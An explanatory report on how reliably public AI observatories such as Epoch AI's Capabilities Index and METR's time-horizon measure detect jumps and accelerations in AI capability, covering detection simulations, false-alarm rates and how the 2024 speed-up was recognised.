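# How reliably public AI observatories detect capability jumps as they happen

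## What public trackers record and what counts as a capability jump

A public AI observatory is an organisation that measures the progress or effects of artificial intelligence and publishes the results. Its trackers are regularly updated public records, mainly of test scores, computing power and harmful events. Legislators, journalists and researchers who have no contacts inside AI companies depend largely on these records to learn that AI has suddenly become more capable. Whether they learn it in time depends on what the trackers record, what counts as a capability jump, and the date from which the delay is measured.

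### The three kinds of tracker

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps several well-known trackers, points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. To address this, Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a formula that gives more credit for success on harder tests. The scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

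A model needs at least four benchmark results before it gets an ECI score. Epoch AI periodically refits the index as new results come in, so an old model's score can move a little even if nobody has retested it. Checking what the index showed on a given day therefore requires a saved copy from that day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of frontier models, those at or near the best performance of their time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

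METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, but relies on experts' estimates for some. It runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

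People often misread this number. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 can work; AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't even on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

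METR adds models to its page whenever it has a new measurement, which takes at least one to two weeks of work, and it skips some releases. METR also changes its task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's latest update on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work that calls for judgment.

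Compute trackers record inputs to AI, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database covers more than 3,500 models, going back to 1950. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff generally add major models within two weeks of release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) notes that the downloadable file refreshes daily. The database classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, regardless of how well it performs. Epoch AI also keeps a database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, the large installations of specialised chips on which companies train and run their models.

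The third kind of tracker records harm. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public, which a small group of editors checks and files. Its own examples include a driverless car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Virginia Commonwealth University's description of the database, *The AI Incident Database* (2025), put the total at more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025. New entries follow no fixed timetable, since each appears after someone has reported an event and an editor has processed the report.

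The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor based on news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, where AI has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The process runs daily on events one to four days old.

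That makes the OECD monitor the fastest of these trackers, but it starts only from a news event. A model could improve enormously without appearing in either incident record if nobody was harmed or no journalist heard about it. The number of entries could also rise without any change in the models because more people were using them.

### Jumps and accelerations

A jump is a one-off gain well above the previous trend, while an acceleration is a lasting rise in the pace of progress. People call both "leaps" or "breakthroughs", but a jump equal to three months of progress leaves capabilities a constant three months ahead of the previous trend, whereas an acceleration puts them further ahead every month.

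Suppose an index of the best available model has been rising by one point a month, and a new best model arrives every three months, so the scores run 100, 103, 106, 109. The trend puts the next model at 112, but it scores 115, which is three months ahead. The table gives four ways this series could continue, including one where the pace never changed and the score was high only because the test happened to suit that model.

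| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 112 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| Jump of three months | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 115 | 118 | 121 | 124 |
| Acceleration to double pace | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 115 | 121 | 127 | 133 |
| Lucky score, no change | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 115 | 115 | 118 | 121 |

At month 12 the last three rows are identical, and no statistical method can separate them, because a single new point cannot determine both the height of a line and its slope. The next model, at month 15, helps but may not be enough. If each score could be off by two points either way, a reading of 118 could mean anything from 116 to 120, and a reading of 121 anything from 119 to 123, so the ranges overlap. They stop overlapping only at month 18, when the two rows are six points apart. Telling a jump from a lucky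 score is harder still, because the rows for those two cases stay three points apart and an analyst has to average over several models.

Real episodes can also combine a one-off jump with a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with earlier models. On three of its four measures, a jump combined with a trend two to three times as fast fitted the data best, although several other curves fitted nearly as well.

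Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling a model a "big leap" assumes a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of heat. Lewis also argues that no measure of AI capability provides such a scale. The ECI is meant to provide one, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

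There is direct evidence that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Models improving at a steady rate would pass quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, and the chart would show a jump that had not occurred. Stating jumps in months of progress at the earlier pace, as in the example above, reduces this problem because it compares a gain with earlier gains on the same scale. However, the scale may still exaggerate gains near the new model's horizon.

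### The chain of dates

A new capability reaches the public record in stages. Training first produces it inside the company. Staff then start using the model as an internal model, meaning one that is not, or not yet, open to the public. The company releases the model, someone outside publishes a first score, and finally a tracker's maintainer states publicly that the trend has changed. The dates below are made up, but they show how much the choice of starting point matters.

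| Stage | Made-up date | Time from here to the tracker's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists inside the company | 1 January | 28 weeks |
| Staff use it | 29 January | 24 weeks |
| The company releases it | 2 April | 15 weeks |
| The first outside score appears | 16 April | 13 weeks |
| A tracker's keeper says that the trend has changed | 16 July | 0 |

"As it happens" means something different in each row. A business deciding which model to buy can reasonably count from the release. Someone who worries about what a company does with a model before anyone else has it, such as using it to build the next one, has to count from January, and by that count the warning took nearly twice as long. Faster testing would shorten only the last two intervals, between the release and the statement. The company controls the time before release, unless it gives outsiders early access.

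The time between a model's release and its first score varies widely. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of each other in November 2025. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December, less than four weeks after its release, and Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after its release. METR's entry for GPT-5 is dated 6 August 2025, the day before the public launch, so an outside score can precede the release when the evaluator has early access.

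The last stage can take far longer. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate, made with access to internal data, of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate came about a year after the slower period ended. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so the public could not see it.

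### Catches, misses, false alarms and delay

A tracker catches a real jump or acceleration if its keeper says publicly, within a stated period, that something has changed. If the keeper says nothing in that period, the tracker has missed it. A high number in a downloadable table counts as a catch only once someone points out that it breaks the trend. A false alarm is a signal of acceleration when the pace has not changed. Detection delay is the time from when the capability first existed, or was first released, to the tracker's public statement, so a delay figure means little without its starting date. In the made-up timeline, with thirteen weeks allowed, the July statement is a catch if the count starts at the first outside score and a miss if it starts at the release.

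Announcing a change sooner increases the risk of a false alarm. In the earlier example, suppose the index's keeper announces a change as soon as one score lands three points above the old trend. She makes an announcement at month 12 in all three doubtful cases, and she is wrong in the case of the lucky score. A colleague who waits for three such scores in a row avoids that false alarm but announces nothing until month 18. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a late warning, and that is partly a political question.

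A late warning is less useful to a policymaker because models keep improving. According to the note for METR, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. At that rate, the best models' time horizon grows by about 15% in three weeks and more than triples in six months. An official who hears of a jump after three weeks is still dealing with roughly the same models. The official has time to commission tests, ask the developer for information, or tell hospitals and power companies to fix weak software before attackers make full use of the new model. After six months, the developer has probably already replaced the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, copies will also have spread that no government can recall.

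## Simulations of how soon a benchmark index can notice faster progress

Researchers can't directly check how quickly an index detects a change in the pace of AI progress, because nobody knows the true pace. In a simulation, they set when the pace changes and count the months until the index shows it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of the method behind the ECI. Under moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the same procedure also raised a false alarm, on average, in 38% of the simulated histories where the pace had not changed.

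### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

The ECI assumes that one number, C, describes each model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs as capability passes that point.

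Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. GPT-5's capability is 150 by definition, so C − D is 4.6 for both benchmarks. Multiplying 4.6 by ARC-AGI's slope gives 0.966, and σ(0.966) is 0.72, so GPT-5 should score 72% on ARC-AGI. The same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML.

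| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

In practice, the index estimates capability from scores, and the same small error in a score shifts the estimate more on some benchmarks than on others. A GPT-5 score five percentage points above expectation would, on its own, put the model's capability about 1.3 ECI points too high if the benchmark were ARC-AGI and 2.6 points too high if it were WeirdML. The errors are much larger near a benchmark's maximum score. A rise from 97% to 99% on ARC-AGI corresponds to more than five ECI points, or about four and a half months of progress at the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

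Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance either, so the procedure has to estimate all three sets of numbers together. The 2025 version starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. The procedure relies on overlap in which tests the models took. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both tests.

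The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1 as the reference point. They gave the procedure no release dates or compute figures, so a rising trend in the results comes from the scores, not from an assumption that newer or larger models are better.

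The first fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model. The index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

In November 2026 Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability and not just a best guess. Barry (2026) presents better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main benefit in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters such scores as 99.9%. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice.

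### How the experiments worked

Ho and colleagues simulated capability as a line that rises by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the paper's scale. From a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, the line rises several times as fast. They placed simulated models along the line at random dates (600 models over ten years in their example) and moved each one up or down by a random amount. Then they added 30 simulated benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily, without speeding up. They used the formula above to generate each model's scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

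The fitting procedure saw only the scores. It had to recover the capabilities without being told that anything had changed. The researchers then took the frontier models and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, letting the data determine where the breakpoint fell. If the slope after the breakpoint, divided by the slope before it, exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected. With a threshold of two, slopes of 0.5 and 1.1 would raise an alarm and slopes of 0.5 and 0.9 would not. (Two is the threshold they used on real scores, where the 2024 speed-up came out just below it.)

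The simulations varied the size of the speed-up (two, four or eight times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that sped up (a quarter or all of them). When every model sped up and noise was at the baseline, the procedure detected a doubled pace in two to three months. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from the lowest to the highest level multiplied the delay by 4.1 on average.

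That last figure is close to the theoretical value for a fitted line. If models arrive at a steady rate, a longer wait provides more points and spreads them over more time, so the uncertainty in the slope is inversely proportional to the wait raised to the power 1.5. The wait needed to detect a given change is therefore proportional to the noise raised to the power two-thirds. The noise in the experiments ranged over a factor of eight, so the wait should range over a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4.

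By the same rule, halving the noise should cut the detection delay by 37%, while doubling the number of frontier models with scores should cut it by only 21%. An observatory with a limited budget would probably gain more from testing the best models on more benchmarks than from adding more models.

In the experiments, the size of the speed-up made very little difference to the delay, which is harder to explain. Moving from a doubled to a quadrupled pace triples the extra progress per month, which by the same rule should roughly halve the delay. Ho and colleagues call the result surprising and offer no explanation. Some of the quick detections may have been false alarms that happened to fall after the breakpoint. A procedure that often raises false alarms will raise some of them soon after a real change, whatever the size of the change. If so, the figure of two to three months is partly due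 to luck.

### Simulated noise and real noise

The paper gives 0.05 units as an example noise level, which puts about 90% of the simulated models within two months of the trend line. The printed equation includes this noise only before the breakpoint. That may be an error in the text, but if the code also left out noise after the breakpoint, detection was easier than the stated noise level implies.

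Real scores are less precise. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, at 162.5 points, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, the interval extends nearly three months of progress in either direction. It covers only the uncertainty in the model's own score. Models also land above or below the trend because some are better than others.

Epoch AI combines both kinds of uncertainty in a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. On 9 June 2026 the trend stood at 162 and the band ran from about 159 to 167. If the pace had doubled that day, typical new records would have pulled ahead of the old trend by 14 points a year while the band slowly widened. A cautious analyst who waited for a typical new record to rise above the band would have waited until around the middle of November. That five-month delay is about twice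 the simulated figure.

The simulated models are also more informative than real ones because they are all close to the frontier, whereas most real releases are smaller, cheaper or weaker than the best model of the day. Only 13 reasoning models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. A window of two to three months will therefore usually contain one or two record-setting models, but sometimes it contains none. Epoch AI's data include 20 further releases but no new record between the release of Claude Fable 5 and mid-August 2026.

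There are so few records that each one matters a lot. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a new record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The band that Epoch AI had calculated for that week from 1 September data also had an upper edge of 174. Taken alone, the score is therefore at the limit of what steady progress would allow, although the comparison is inexact because the fitting method changed in between.

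### How much an alarm should change a reader's mind

The false-alarm rate in the experiments ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and on how long the researchers watched. An average of 38% means that 38 out of 100 histories with a steady pace set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are false is a different number, which depends on how often real accelerations occur, and no simulation can establish that.

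Suppose, purely for illustration, that progress speeds up in 20% of the periods observed and that the procedure detects 90% of those cases. Out of 1,000 periods, 200 would contain a real acceleration, and 180 of those would trigger an alarm. Of the 800 steady periods, 38%, or 304, would also trigger one. Only 180 of the 484 alarms, or about 37%, would be real, so any given alarm would more likely be false than real.

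The next table keeps the 90% and varies the rest.

| How often the pace really speeds up | Alarms that are real, at 14% false-alarm rate | At 38% | At 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of periods | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% of periods | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% of periods | 87% | 70% | 63% |

The reader's starting belief matters at least as much as the quality of the procedure. The alarm could be fairly strong confirmation for someone who already had good reason to expect an acceleration, perhaps because AI systems were taking over more of the research, but it is nearly useless to someone who thinks accelerations are rare.

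The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the example, 516 of the 1,000 periods pass without an alarm, and only 20 of those contain a real acceleration, so seeing no alarm would lower the probability of an acceleration from 20% to about 4%. This result depends heavily on the assumed 90% detection rate, though, and the paper gives no other rate to use instead. It also refers readers to an appendix for a detailed analysis of false alarms, but the appendix doesn't include one.

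Ho and colleagues conclude that the procedure can flag possible accelerations for further investigation but should not be treated as conclusive on its own. A second alarm from a fully independent source with the same error rates would raise the 37% to 58%, but such a source is hard to find. METR's time horizon, the obvious candidate, is not fully independent because Epoch AI already uses METR's results as one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, and the two trackers test many of the same skills.

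### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation treats each model as created, dated and scored at the same moment. The detection delay of two to three months therefore starts when faster progress first appears in models that outsiders can test. If a company speeds up internally and releases the resulting model four months later, the public detects the change six to seven months after the capability first existed.

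Late scores add further delay, because a real model needs several benchmark results before it enters the index. In the Bayesian version, according to Epoch AI, at least four of a model's scores must lie between 10% and 90%. This rule keeps out models that the benchmarks cannot measure well. But it could also delay the score of the kind of model an early-warning system exists to catch. If a model scored above 90% on most of the available tests, someone would have to run it on harder ones before it could enter the index.

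The simulated change is also abrupt. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language companion to the paper, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous and may need other methods. If the pace doubles overnight, capabilities are three months ahead of the old trend after three months. If the pace instead rises evenly to double over a year, they are less than two weeks ahead after three months and take eight and a half months to get three months ahead. Acceleration is arguably more likely to be gradual if it comes from AI systems slowly taking over parts of AI research.

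The procedure cannot represent a one-off jump followed by progress at the old pace, because it fits two lines that must meet at the breakpoint. The closest fit tilts the second line upwards, which looks like an acceleration. The experiments include no such jumps, so they do not show how often this would happen.

Simulated models take a random quarter of the benchmarks, whereas real developers choose which results to publish and can train their models with particular tests in mind. Ho and colleagues checked for this in the real data by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. If such a gap were real and constant, it would raise the whole trend without making it steeper. If it developed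 within a few months, it could be mistaken for faster progress, because a doubled pace adds only about 0.14 units in three months.

New benchmarks also depend on current models, because people write them when existing ones have become too easy and often aim them at what the models do badly. The simulation leaves out this dependence, and difficulty rises in a straight line whatever the models do. Lewis argues that because of the dependence, a speed-up that appears in both the ECI and the time horizon, as one did in 2024, may be a measurement artefact that the two share.

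### Whether sequential methods would do better

Ho and colleagues call their detector ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing, which they did not try, might do better. These methods are designed for cases where the analyst must decide after each new observation whether to raise an alarm or keep waiting.

Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst ran a test with a 5% false alarm rate once a month, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. Results that share most of their data are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Searching for the best breakpoint raises it further, because the search tends to pick the random fluctuation that looks most like a change in trend.

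A standard sequential method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers use to detect drift in a manufacturing process. In the made-up index from the previous section, which rises one point a month with a new top model every three months, each new model should gain three points on the last one. After each release, the analyst takes the actual gain, subtracts the expected three points and a small allowance of one point, and adds the result to a running total. She resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it exceeds three.

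| Running total at month | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of three months | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Acceleration to double pace | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Lucky score, no change | 2 | 0 | 0 |

She announces the acceleration at month 15 and announces nothing in the other two cases. The colleague who waits for three high scores in a row doesn't announce it until month 18. Settings that work on an example this tidy are easy to pick, though. If the lucky model had scored 117 instead of 115, the total would have reached four at month 12 and triggered a false alarm.

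The method lets the analyst control the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The analyst can simulate years of steady progress, find the limit that produces, for example, only one false alarm every five years, and then see how long detection would take with that limit. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers instead set a threshold for the ratio of slopes first and found afterwards that it gave false alarms in 38% of steady histories.

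In theory, CUSUM also has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms, provided that the observations are independent and the analyst knows how the data behave before and after the change. The ECI meets neither condition well. Models are tested on many of the same benchmarks, so their errors are related, and nobody knows in advance how fast progress will be after a change.

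Some improvements do not need a sequential method. In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI used a criterion that penalises extra parameters, so a breakpoint is accepted only if it substantially improves the fit. It also repeated the analysis with values filled in for every day between releases, because a burst of new models can otherwise look like faster progress. Both steps should reduce false alarms, but Epoch AI was comparing curves over several years of past data and gives no false-alarm rate for live use.

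A better rule would probably lower the 38% false alarm rate a good deal with a similar delay, since the original detector did little to control it. But a new record arrives only every seven or eight weeks, and each score is uncertain by almost three months of progress, so any rule strict enough to avoid frequent false alarms will usually have to wait for several records.

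## How the 2024 speed-up was read at the time and afterwards

The best-documented real change in the pace of AI progress happened in 2024, and trackers took much longer to report it than the two to three months found in the simulations. METR raised the possibility in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning models came out. Nine months later, in December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the pace had nearly doubled. Exactly what changed, and when, is still debatable.

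### The first six months

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In the ECI scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1-mini has 136.6 points and the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has 130. Part of that gain was expected from the earlier trend, because the trend line for non-reasoning models had reached 132.6 by then. The line for reasoning models starts at 137.3, so the jump was about 4.7 points, or nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

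The scores alone could hardly have justified an alarm before mid-December. In the week o1-mini was released, the range in which Epoch AI would expect the next non-reasoning record was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini fell inside it. The first record clearly above the range was the full o1, released on 17 December, which scored 142.7, against an upper limit of 139. The range draws on models released up to February 2025, so an analyst working in 2024 would have had fewer data points and probably a wider range.

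Nobody could look these scores up at the time, because METR did not introduce the time horizon until March 2025 and the paper on the method behind the ECI came later that year. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that leading AI companies were gaining less than before from training ever larger models. Companies can improve models in other ways, so this did not have to mean that progress was slowing, but it was easy to read as news that AI had stalled. Scores calculated later show no stall, and even among non-reasoning models, the record ECI score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 135 in December.

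Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, were the first to suggest a speed-up from the time-horizon data. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubled every 212 days. The doubling time for models from 2024 alone was 104 days, about half as long. They warned that the difference was hard to distinguish from noise because only six of their models dated from 2024 or 2025, and they called for a later test of whether the slope had changed.

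Kwa and colleagues also suggested a possible cause. Companies had begun to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task successfully, to train models to carry out long series of actions. The researchers thought this was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it, but allowed that the early gains might be a one-time boost, so they could not tell whether they were seeing a jump or an acceleration.

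Most readers probably learned of the result from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language summary dated 19 March. Its headline figure is the seven-month doubling time. METR was fairly confident only that the true figure lay between one and four doublings a year, a range that includes both the long-run pace (1.7 a year) and the 2024 pace (3.5). METR mentions the possible speed-up further down, noting that using only the 2024 and 2025 data would move the forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

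The evidence for a speed-up strengthened after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to the revised *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, o3 lay so far above the long-run trend that chance would rarely explain it (p = 0.006). But this result concerns a single model, so it fits a jump as well as an acceleration. Other evidence weakened, as the doubling time for 2024 models lengthened from 104 days to 143, reducing the apparent speed-up from about 2 times the long-run pace to about 1.4 times.

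### Confirmation in December 2025

Epoch AI published a more definite finding in December 2025. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that had set an ECI record since December 2021, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The date that fitted best was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

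The data favoured the broken line over a single straight one, but not overwhelmingly. The broken line was 13.5 times as well supported on one standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and 5.7 times on a stricter one. On the stricter figure, a reader who had put the probability of an acceleration at 20% should have raised it to about 59%. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on random resamples of the records, the straight line still scored better on the stricter criterion about one time in five.

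Ho and colleagues ran their own detector on real scores at about the same time. They too found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of two, so the detector raised no alarm, although it had raised false alarms in 38% of simulated histories with a steady pace. This is partly a result of where the threshold is set. If the pace exactly doubles, errors will push the estimated ratio below two about as often as above it, so a single check will miss roughly half of all true doublings.

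Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast that extended the existing trend in a straight line from the start of September 2024, a date they chose as a worst case because it was just before reasoning models arrived. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year. The size of the error depends heavily on which trend line is extended, though. Extending the line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning models alone would have given a record of about 138 at the time of GPT-5's release, when GPT-5 scored 150.

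The detection delay ranges from three months to two years, depending on the starting date and on which statement counts as detection.

| Counting from | METR's suggestion, 19 March 2025 | Epoch AI's finding, December 2025 | Epoch AI's fuller test, 16 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted breakpoint, 8 April 2024 | 11 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| First reasoning models, 12 September 2024 | 6 months | 15 months | 19 months |
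| Release of o1, 17 December 2024 | 3 months | 12 months | 16 months |

The first row is the least certain, because the 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The other rows start from a public release, so they omit the period when only OpenAI had the models.

METR caught the speed-up in March 2025 only if "may have accelerated" counts as saying that something had changed. That wording was useful to readers willing to act on a suspicion. Others had to wait for the December figure. By then, eight more ECI records had followed o1-mini, and the best score had risen by 18 points, nearly three years of progress at the earlier pace. Some of this delay should not recur, since both measures now exist, but there will again be few records to judge from at first. When METR made its suggestion, only o1 had set a new record since o1-mini.

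### Eight curves and four metrics

The December analysis compared a broken line only with a straight one, but progress might have been speeding up smoothly all along. In that case, any breakpoint would be an artifact of the method. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves: a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one optional bend, and five smooth curves that steepen at different rates. The most extreme of the smooth curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

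A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance. Epoch AI also removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, but described this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

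It ran the whole procedure on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the set of machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best. That fit benefited somewhat from hindsight, because it sorts models by a label that people adopted only after reasoning models had proved important. Exponential and hyperbolic curves did nearly as well, but they imply that progress is still speeding up, whereas two straight lines imply that it moved to a new steady pace.

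A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that the test's setup could explain this, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. The result is also weak evidence against an acceleration. The series has only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could easily go unnoticed.

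Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. The 13 reasoning-model records, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, lie close to a straight line. This fits a jump followed by a new steady pace better than it fits continued acceleration, at least for public models until June 2026.

The comparison is limited because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. The slower line, for non-reasoning models, therefore ends there, and nobody can check whether those models would have kept improving at 6 points a year.

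### A break before its supposed cause

The fitted break comes five months before the first reasoning model, and even its 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before that model. Taken at face value, the date rules out the usual explanation that reasoning models caused the speed-up.

Much of the discrepancy may come from the method, which fits two lines that must meet and so cannot represent a jump. Epoch AI's later trend lines allow a rough check. The non-reasoning line rises by 6.4 points a year before rounding. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and is 4.7 points higher when it starts on 12 September 2024. The gap shrinks by 7.8 points for each year the lines are extended backwards, so they cross 0.6 years earlier, in early February. A method that has to join the lines would therefore tend to date the break months too early, even if nothing changed until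 September.

There are also signs of an earlier change. The non-reasoning record hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). Over the next year it rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. However, GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130, so the true path may have been steadier.

METR's measurements also support this. In the figures Epoch AI reproduces, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, has a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview.

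Epoch AI accepts that the division is not clean. Within a few months, companies began giving models more computing power while they answered, using more reinforcement learning in training, and having models write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning could have improved some models before any of them wrote out long chains of reasoning. It is probably safer to attribute the speed-up to these changes together than to reasoning models alone.

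When Epoch AI analysed METR's time horizons in the same way, it found a rise of only 40%, with the break in October 2024. The same method therefore gives dates six months apart on the two trackers, so "during 2024" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The date matters because METR's estimate of a faster pace at Anthropic uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

### Whether the two trackers confirm each other

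Ho and colleagues treat the appearance of a speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon as confirmation that it was real, but the same fault could have distorted both measures. Critics point out that reasoning models arrived at the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The ECI may therefore have shifted towards measuring what the newest models did best.

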